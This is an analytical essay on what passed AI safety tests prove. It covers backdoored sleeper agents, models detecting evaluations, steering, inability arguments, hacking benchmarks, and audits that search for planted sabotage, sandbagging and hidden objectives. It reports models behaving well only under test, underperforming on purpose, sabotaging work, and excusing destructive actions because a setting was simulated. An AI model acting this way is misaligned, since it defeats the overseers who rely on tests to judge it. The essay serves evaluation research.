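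The model improved only under test conditions, much as de Havilland's overloads strengthened its Comet test section but not the fleet. A developer who saw only the red team's results would have concluded that training had worked. Like other experiments with planted backdoors, this one does not show that ordinary training produces such flaws.

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) later qualified the result. Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. This cue is more natural than a fixed marker, and developers can't easily include future events in a test. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors well, though it worked poorly against simpler cues, and the difference was smaller in the largest model tested. This shows that persistence depends on the cue, but the models were modest in size, so the finding may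 not hold in today's largest models.

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) describes a probe, a simple formula that classifies a model's internal activity. The probe identified almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, and building it required no examples of the backdoor. The researchers cautioned that deliberately planting a backdoor may make it unusually visible inside the model. Their result weakens the claim that such flaws are undetectable, but it does not make the red team's clean result more reliable.

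Training on failures can also produce real improvement. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more tasks that taught it to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only giving up. On tests of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, its average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same point without those tasks, scored about 4.1. Anthropic did not train the model on these tests, so the improvement extended to some new situations. But all the tests were simulations, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

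In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. Anthropic suggests that because models spend so much of their training in simulations, they may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. The rate fell as training went on, so the company does not think training consistently rewarded the behavior.

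### Realistic tests and internal measurements

One response is to build tests that a model cannot distinguish from actual use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to do this. Testers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and have the new model continue them. Because the prompts come from real users, they contain few of the clues that give away an invented scenario, and they cover whatever people currently ask about. Developers can later compare the predicted rates of misbehavior with the rates in actual use, which is a much better check than a tester's opinion of a scenario's realism.

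Drawing test conversations from ordinary use substantially improves a test's estimate of everyday misbehavior, but it gives up the overload of a proof test because these conversations put only ordinary pressure on the model. The test is more like watching people climb a ladder than loading the ladder with 200 kg. To learn how a model would behave if it found an administrator's password, testers must either wait for a conversation in which that happens or invent one. A convincing conversation is harder to invent when the opportunity is rarer and more dangerous.

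Testers can instead try to measure, inside the model, whether it recognizes a test, and correct for that. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models. They derived each probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an evaluator. Given one prompt from a standard test and one message from a real user, the best probe for each model could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds of prompt also differ in subject and style, which may account for some of that success.

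The models' replies were a poor guide to this internal signal. An automatic judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe and the judge never exceeded 0.19, and in most models it was no better than for a probe pointing in a random direction. A tester who counts only the replies that mention a test could therefore miss much of the models' evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

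Heidari and colleagues also added the probe's pattern to four models' internal activity as they wrote, a technique called steering. Steering towards recognition made the models mention tests more, raising their scores by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering away from recognition did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero, and strong steering in either direction could damage the replies. The experiment measured how much the models mentioned tests, so it does not show whether steering would have changed misbehavior.

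In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, when it recognized a test and to leave them out in ordinary use. Steering the model away from recognizing tests made it write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt clearly indicated a test. The researchers derived the steering pattern from the model as it was before this training, so a developer might be able to do the same without knowing what the hidden behavior is.

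Hua and colleagues tested for a known and harmless behavior, the use of type hints, so they could see that the steering had worked. A tester looking for an unknown flaw cannot check this way. If a steered model still behaves well, the model may be sound, or the steering may have failed to make it treat the test as real.

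## Dangerous-capability tests and the order of task difficulty

An evaluator who tests whether a model can break into a computer network counts failure as the safe result. The test is usually easier than a real break-in, because the practice network is small and nobody is watching it for intruders. This reverses a proof test, in which a part passes by withstanding a load greater than it is expected to meet in use.

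The reasoning still depends on monotone failure, since it assumes that a model that cannot break into a poorly defended network cannot break into a well-defended one. But unlike a ladder, which always bears as much weight as it can, a model may fail at a task within its ability. The evaluator may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it may have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

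### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues compare it to arguing that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant.

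A red team begins by listing ways in which the model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. Letting a model try to develop a biological weapon would be dangerous, so the team instead designs safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not cause the catastrophe. For example, a model might copy itself across the internet and earn money to keep itself running. The suggested proxy is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs.

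The developer then has to show that the model fails at the proxies even with thorough elicitation, and that it will not gain the missing ability after release. The developer also has to argue that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who might misuse the model. That is hard to establish, because a red team will always miss something and people keep inventing better software for running models.

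Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety. The evaluator tests the model on a series of easier versions of the dangerous task and finds the hardest one the model can do. The margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and the real attack. Evaluators already grade tasks this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts hacking tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, and reports tests on a simplified version of self-replication.

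A margin is a distance, so it needs a scale of difficulty that includes both the proxy and the real harm.

### From a strict order to a chance of success

The inability argument works perfectly if the tasks form a Guttman scale, which the sociologist Louis Guttman described in the 1940s. On such a scale, anyone who can do one task can do every easier task. A weightlifter who can lift 60 kg can also lift 40 kg, so one who fails at 40 kg will also fail at 60 kg. This condition is demanding because a Guttman scale permits only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations of success and failure on ten tasks.

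Language models rarely succeed always or never, so a usable scale has to deal in chances. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed a standard formula for school tests:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. When θ equals b, the model succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

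If a model's ability is 3 units below a task's difficulty, the model succeeds 4.7% of the time. In ten independent tries, it would succeed at least once about 38% of the time. Keeping the chance of any success in ten tries below 1% would require a gap of about 6.9 units.

The formula relates a model's performance on one task to its performance on a harder one, much as the fracture equation relates a part's behavior under different loads. If a model succeeds at a proxy task 5% of the time and the real attack is 3 units harder, the model should succeed at the real attack about 0.26% of the time. But the evaluator has to know that the gap is 3 units, and nobody can let models attack a real power grid to measure it.

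### How the order can reverse

The Rasch formula assumes that a gain in ability improves the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Some tasks discriminate more sharply than others, and a more general formula allows for this with a number a for each task:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose a practice network has one deliberate weakness, which a model can exploit only if it knows a particular technique. A small difference in ability then greatly changes the chance of success, so a might be 2. The real network is harder overall but has many possible weaknesses, and finding one depends partly on luck, so a might be 0.5. If the practice network has difficulty 0 and the real one has difficulty 1, the chances of success are as follows.

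| Model's ability (θ) | Practice network | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 18% |
| −1 | 12% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 62% |

The practice network is easier than the real one for capable models, as the evaluator intended, but harder for weak models, which are the ones an evaluator would judge safe using an inability argument. An evaluator who saw the weakest model fail 98% of the time on the practice network would expect it to do even worse against the real network, but it would succeed there almost one time in five.

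### How well difficulty orders real tasks

Early evidence was mixed on whether models find tasks difficult in the same order as people do. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested older models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Questions that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too. But the models still made mistakes on questions that people found easy, and the newer models had improved mostly on the hard questions. Failing an easy question therefore did not mean a model would fail every harder one.

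METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, has the best-known scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks and had models attempt each task about eight times. The tasks ranged from picking out a file by its name, which took a few seconds, to software projects that took a day or more. The researchers then fitted a version of the Rasch formula in which human time stands in for difficulty:

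P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β ln(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is a slope fitted to each model, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The average trend is strong, with human time accounting for about 80% of the variation in success rates. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

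The spread around that trend is wide. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of equal human length "vary widely in difficulty for models", and o3 completed several tasks that took people more than four hours. The models' horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than for 50%. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a task must take people about 33 times as long as the model's 50% horizon before success falls to 4.7%, which is a margin of 3 units. For o3, that would be a task of about 60 hours.

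The scale also depends on whose time the evaluator measures. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. With the same slope, using contractors' times instead of maintainers' shifts a task's difficulty by 1.4 to 2.5 units.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Over the whole range, the time humans take on a task predicted its difficulty well. But difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that fails at three-minute tasks may be close to succeeding at half-hour ones. The data supported one part of the Rasch model, a single slope for all models, which predicted new results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. However, the analysis assumed that one number describes a task's difficulty and another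 a model's ability, and it did not test whether some tasks separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply than others do.

In the same data, repeated tries are far from independent. If they were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Repeating a failed attempt therefore helps a model less than the calculation with ten tries suggests. An evaluator also learns little more from ten failures with one set of instructions than from the first few, and an attacker can change the instructions.

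Outside software, the time a task takes people is a weaker guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found it a poor predictor of success at understanding video, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. An evaluator who tests for help with biological weapons therefore cannot assume that METR's trend applies.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Yet METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains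 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week, so a model that fails at it may still be able to complete week-long programming projects.

The order of difficulty can also fail to hold within hacking. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for challenges at each level.

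| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at every level except elite. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the difficulty labels are less informative than they appear, since assuming that harder challenges go worse would not have led anyone from Sol's 14% on easy challenges to its 17% on hard ones.

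Evaluators could check their proxies before relying on them. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how similar tasks are and testing whether success at a proxy predicts success at similar tasks. Their example threshold is that the prediction should explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on new data. That would be better than guesswork, but a proxy that barely met this threshold would leave three quarters of the variation unexplained.

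### Failures that better elicitation reverses

Even a perfect ordering of tasks by difficulty is no use if the model can do the easy task but the evaluator fails to get it to do so. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. An evaluator without the password would see only the weaker performance. Further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden abilities in full, but the researchers warned that this method may be unreliable when no such demonstrations exist, for example because the model is better at the task than any person.

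Tests can also greatly understate what an ordinary model can do, even when nobody is hiding anything. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. When a different team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

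On the Rasch scale, the rise from 5% to 71% is about 3.8 units. The conversion is rough because the figures are averages over many programs, but the gain is larger than the 3-unit margin in the worked example. If a developer had relied on such a margin, another team's software would have erased it without any change to the model.

Newer tests leave a gap of unknown size between the measured result and what the model can do. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The institute allowed it 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, and The Decoder reports that performance was still rising at that limit. A higher limit would probably have produced more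 successes.

A model may also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the dangerous capability. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which targets industrial control systems like those in power plants. It got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure was almost no evidence about whether it could attack that equipment. An attacker who already had a way past the office network could have skipped the part where the model got stuck. A newer version later completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

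A model can also contribute to harm without completing the whole task itself. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. If novices succeed at a harmful task 2% of the time alone and 10% of the time with the model's help, the model has made them five times as likely to succeed. A test of the model alone could miss this increase, because the model might fail every time without a person.

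### Lower limits, upper limits and wide margins

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower limits on a model's capability but not upper ones. A model that completes a task can do it, but when a model fails, the evaluator has no principled way to tell whether someone with better methods would have gotten it to succeed. A model may also learn a missing skill from material it reads while working, so near misses on the parts of a task are weak evidence that it cannot do the whole task.

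They also question whether harmless precursor abilities will appear before dangerous ones, as developers hope. Both could appear together if a single advance in training produced them. A developer who tests each new model would then find neither ability in one model and both in the next, with no warning period.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle. When people misuse a model, only the abilities they can draw out of it matter, so a test that finds no dangerous ability could be reassuring if the evaluators were better than any attacker at drawing abilities out. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose those advantages if someone steals the model or its developer publishes it. The exception does not cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered.

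The margin of safety answers part of this case. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote earlier the same year and so were not replying directly, point out that GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds, and The Last Ones would take people about 20 hours, or 36,000 times as long. Extending METR's formula that far, with the same slope as before, puts the attack about 9 units beyond the model. Better tools worth 3.8 units would still leave a gap of more than 5. This extrapolation is crude, and people don't need it to be confident that GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it shows why an evaluator can dismiss some risks without trying every possible tool.

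Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test does not set an upper limit as a proof test does. But a developer may not need such a limit to decide whether to release a model. It is enough for the margin to be much larger than any plausible gain from better elicitation plus the uncertainty about how difficult the real task is. GPT-2's margin was large enough. For leading models, the uncertainty alone can be large. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than 2 units.

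Clymer and colleagues themselves rated inability arguments as strong for weak models and poorly suited to very capable ones. In hacking, these arguments no longer work for the leading models. Before releasing its Astra models, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" its Critical level of hacking ability, which includes planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, and it strengthened its safeguards accordingly. OpenAI treated the lack of a convincing margin as a reason to act, which is sensible when a test cannot establish an upper limit.

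### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from its hardest simulated company network. The institute had deliberately left a way into its earlier networks, but not into Zero Energy, which also had stronger security controls.

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
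| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Sol came out in July, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. By the time outsiders could read about Sol's failures, those failures no longer reflected what the best available models could do. The network had taken five months to build, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the institute's chief executive, who had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The newer Astra model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model.

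The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for this test, so the results measure what the models can do, not what the public versions would do if asked. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly what an intruder with a foothold but no passwords would have. The Astra models' success therefore does not show that they could break into a defended company from outside.

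These conditions make Sol's failure more informative, because it failed even though there were no safeguards or defenders and it didn't have to get in from outside. But the institute warns that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It also describes the results for the Astra models as "a floor, not a ceiling".

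Before April, no publicly released model had completed even The Last Ones. An inability argument made then would have inferred that models that failed on the weakly defended network would also fail on the hardened one, and this would have been correct for the models of the day. But nobody could have calculated how large the margin was or how long it would last. Thesis9 reports that the institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot precisely quantify the difference.

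The pace has also been difficult to forecast. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the revised projection. A task 33 times as long as a model can complete would come within reach of its successors in about 40 months if that length doubled every 8 months, but in about 24 months if it doubled every 4.7.

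## What a passed test is worth when the failure law is unknown

A negative result from an imperfect medical test makes a disease less likely without ruling it out. How much less likely depends on how often the test catches the disease and how often it gives a false alarm. Similarly, without a failure law, a passed adversarial test makes a flaw in an AI less likely but cannot exclude it the way a proof test excludes a deep crack. Kaur shows how to calculate what a pass is worth, and considers it an overcorrection to conclude from this limit, as some critics have, that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

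### How a clean result changes the odds

Suppose a red team completes a campaign against a model, trying whatever it likes, and gets nothing harmful. Let q1 be the chance that such a campaign elicits harm from a flawed model, and q0 the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. (q0 is rarely zero, because even an acceptable model may slip under a determined attack.) After n independent campaigns with no harm,

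new odds of a flaw = old odds × [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9.

The same formula applies to a proof test. Every crack above the size limit breaks the part, so q1 is 1, the fraction is zero, and a single survival rules those cracks out. This holds whatever the prior chance of a crack and whatever share of usable parts the test destroys (q0). For an AI model, q1 is below 1 and someone has to estimate it, so the result also depends on the prior chance of a flaw and on q0.

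The table shows the chance that a model is flawed if it was 10% before testing and q0 is 0.1.

| q1 | After one clean campaign | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (proof test) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

The same clean report can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence. In the last row, the campaign succeeds equally often against flawed and acceptable models, so a clean report does not help tell them apart. A tester facing one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier is in this position.

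A clean result can also be weak evidence when q1 is high. If a campaign elicits harm from 90% of flawed models but also from 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is flawed only from 10% to about 7%. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate the wrong measure of a test's value. A red team that can break almost any model is very useful for finding faults, but its rare failures are weak evidence that a model is acceptable.

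Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a flawed model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a sound one, Kaur's rule is to release only when the odds of a flaw are 1 to 100 or lower. With a q1 of 0.9, one clean campaign brings the odds to 1 to 80, slightly above the threshold, and a second brings them well below it. With a q1 of 0.3, the developer would need ten clean campaigns. A pass can justify a release without proving that the flaw is absent, provided the developer knows roughly what q1 and q0 are.

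### Prompts and campaigns

For a fixed set of prompts, each prompt can count as a trial. If a model gives no harmful reply to n independent prompts, then with 95% confidence its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This comes to 0.57% for the 520 prompts in AdvBench and 0.03% for a developer with 10,000 refusals. Even 0.03% would allow about 300 harmful replies if people sent the model a million such prompts.

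These limits are useful for common harms but nearly useless for rare ones. A model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a harmful reply. At 1 in 1,000 the chance is 59%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 95%. A tester would need about 46,000 replies, all harmless, to shift the odds tenfold in favor of a harm rate of 1 in 20,000 over one of 1 in 10,000.

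The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but test designers often write many variations on one template. If each template has 25 variations and the replies to them are weakly correlated (0.1), 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

A red-teaming expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different person and no shared notes. Kaur warns that counting the prompts separately is the most likely way for an evaluator to exaggerate a result. But a skilled campaign can be much stronger evidence than a single prompt. One clean campaign with a q1 of 0.9 and a q0 of 0.1 shifts the odds as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would if the two harm rates were 0.1% and 0.05%.

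### The distribution behind a bound

A limit of this kind applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it would not cover the model that refuses in English and complies in Swahili. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use without some assumption that links the test prompts to actual use. In existing tests, prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another but only about 0.06 to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary, however, and the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers send.

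Attacks spread over a whole conversation are harder to cover than single prompts. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) put probability bounds on such attacks. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, language models wrote related but less harmful questions. The researchers kept 100 per goal and linked those with similar meanings.

They then wrote rules for drawing random conversations from the 100 questions. One rule picks questions independently and sometimes adds a jailbreak prompt. Another follows a chain of linked questions. An adaptive rule moves towards the harmful goal when the model answers and backs away when it refuses. For each goal and rule, the researchers ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the chance of a catastrophic reply. The table gives the median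 intervals for the cybercrime goals under two of the rules.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 20% to 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 54% to 81% |

The adaptive rule was apparently more dangerous for Claude and the random rule more dangerous for DeepSeek, so a bound for one rule is not a safe bound for the other. The lower ends of the intervals are more informative than the upper ends, because they show that DeepSeek-R1 gives harmful replies in most conversations of the first kind.

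The upper ends are much weaker assurances of safety. A model that gives no harmful reply in all 50 conversations still has an upper limit of 7.1%, and lowering that to 0.1% would take nearly 3,700 conversations without a harmful reply. A limit on an average also allows many failures. Five different questions drawn from the 100 can form about 9 billion conversations, and 7.1% of those is more than 600 million. An attacker needs only one harmful reply, and has no reason to choose conversations at random or keep to those 100 questions.

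### Positive controls

To estimate q1, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the flaw. They test it as they would any other model and record whether they find the flaw. The standard for aircraft inspectors, 90% detection at 95% confidence, works the same way. An inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 meets it, because someone with a true detection rate below 90% would find all 29 less than 5% of the time.

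AI developers often build models with known flaws, but according to Kaur they almost never report how often their tests find those flaws. Estimating q0 is even harder because it requires models that the testers know to be acceptable. When testers can only put an upper limit on q0, they can use that limit in the formula to avoid overstating what a pass is worth.

Some people expect q1 to be high for the flaws that matter most. Apollo Research's *We need a science of evals* called for more rigorous methods, including ways to establish upper bounds on models' capabilities. One commenter replied that such bounds are very hard to establish and that a demonstration of danger is usually enough to prompt a response, so evaluators should "get really good at finding the scary demos quickly". The commenter expected that if a model were really dangerous, teams of smart red-teamers would have a good chance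 of finding out. Apollo replied that people will treat a failure to find danger as evidence of safety anyway, especially when a release depends on it.

The commenter's expectation is a claim about q1, so positive controls can test it.

### Teams that searched for planted flaws

In several experiments, one group has planted a flaw in a model and another group, without being told what it is, has tried to find it. An early example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), trained a model to exploit errors in how its training scored it and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to a later summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). All four teams examined the same model with the same flaw, so the result is weak evidence of how often teams would find other flaws.

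Anthropic later tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign models. An automated agent ran hundreds of scenarios, in which it could read the models' private reasoning and write the opening words of their replies. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

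The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, in some cases including stated plans for sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behavior. A developer who relied only on the automated summary would therefore have had a much lower q1 from the same test data.

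The UK AI Security Institute set its auditors a harder task in a game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on capability tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One, called Cedar, imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation. The red team gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms.

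The auditors could inspect the models' internals throughout. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity, but could not train the models. They suspected all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that they caught it, but they became less suspicious of Oak.

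| Audit | Flawed models caught | Benign models wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, researcher with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| UK institute, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| UK institute, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In both of the institute's phases, the auditors suspected a larger share of the benign models than of the flawed ones. If those shares were the true q0 and q1, passing the audit would raise the probability that a model is flawed. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, and the red team had designed the benign models to look suspicious. Anthropic's audit also covered too few models to justify much confidence in it. At 95% confidence, catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a q1 as low as 37%, and clearing two benign models out of two with a q0 as high as 78%.

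Later analysis showed that the auditors could have caught Oak by training it on one correct answer to a hacking task, but they ran out of time to try this. This kind of training restored the full abilities of both underperforming models. It also raised the scores of some benign models, so it was better at removing the flaw than at showing which models had it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use it as a precaution, even before they know whether a model is underperforming.

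### A larger set of controls

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behavior and half on documents that described it. They trained all 56 not to confess when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behavior.

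With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best extra tool raised the rate to 58.0% by using a second model to generate many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools for reading the target's internal activity helped less. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession. On that hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

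These rates are not quite values of q1, because the agent had to name the behavior, which is harder than noticing something is wrong, but it had ten guesses. Since every model had a hidden behavior, the experiment also can't be used to estimate q0. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might well do better.

The agent's results also varied more than the averages show. With ordinary chat access, it found one behavior, withholding information from people who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but it found another, agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 17. With summaries from a separate auditing program, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41.

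This unevenness matters for the exponent n in Kaur's formula, which assumes that each campaign has an independent chance of finding the flaw. Suppose a campaign has a q1 of 0.3 because it always finds 3 kinds of flaw out of 10 and always misses the rest. Repeating the campaign will miss whatever the first run missed. After ten clean campaigns, the formula would put the chance of a flaw below 1%, but if false alarms recur in the same way, the chance stays at about 8%. A developer who has already run one kind of audit will usually learn more from a different kind than from repeating the first.

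### From planted flaws to natural ones

A positive control gives the right q1 only if testers find its planted flaw about as easily as they would find flaws that arise in ordinary training. Planted flaws may be easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models trained on narrow topics with that of the same models before that training. The difference revealed the topic even on unrelated web text. A model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cake when the researchers amplified this difference and asked for a joke about a physicist.

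An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces. A flaw that develops gradually throughout training may leave no traces, and testers may have no earlier, unflawed version of the model for comparison.

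Taylor and colleagues point out that a planted control can also be biased in the opposite direction. Their red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about when to do it. A model that learned to underperform by accident might plan this in its written reasoning, where a monitor could see it.

Models that recognize tests make the estimate even less reliable. A planted flaw may appear even when the model suspects a test, while a natural one may stay hidden. Suppose testers measure a q1 of 0.9 on their controls, but a model with a natural flaw recognizes half of all campaigns and behaves well in those. The true q1 is then 0.45, and a clean campaign in the earlier example leaves a 6.4% chance of a flaw instead of 1.2%.

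Natural flaws that someone has already identified would make better controls. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated red-teaming agent found some behaviors that nobody had planted, including the tendency of two copies of Claude Opus 4 to express spiritual bliss in long conversations with each other. But the two copies do this very often, so it is an easy case, and a rare or concealed behavior would be a better test.

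Anthropic's usual pre-release tests missed the severity of Claude Mythos 5's reckless hacking, which emerged in exercises meant to measure hacking skill. That failure weakens the hope that skilled teams will find real dangers when they look for them.

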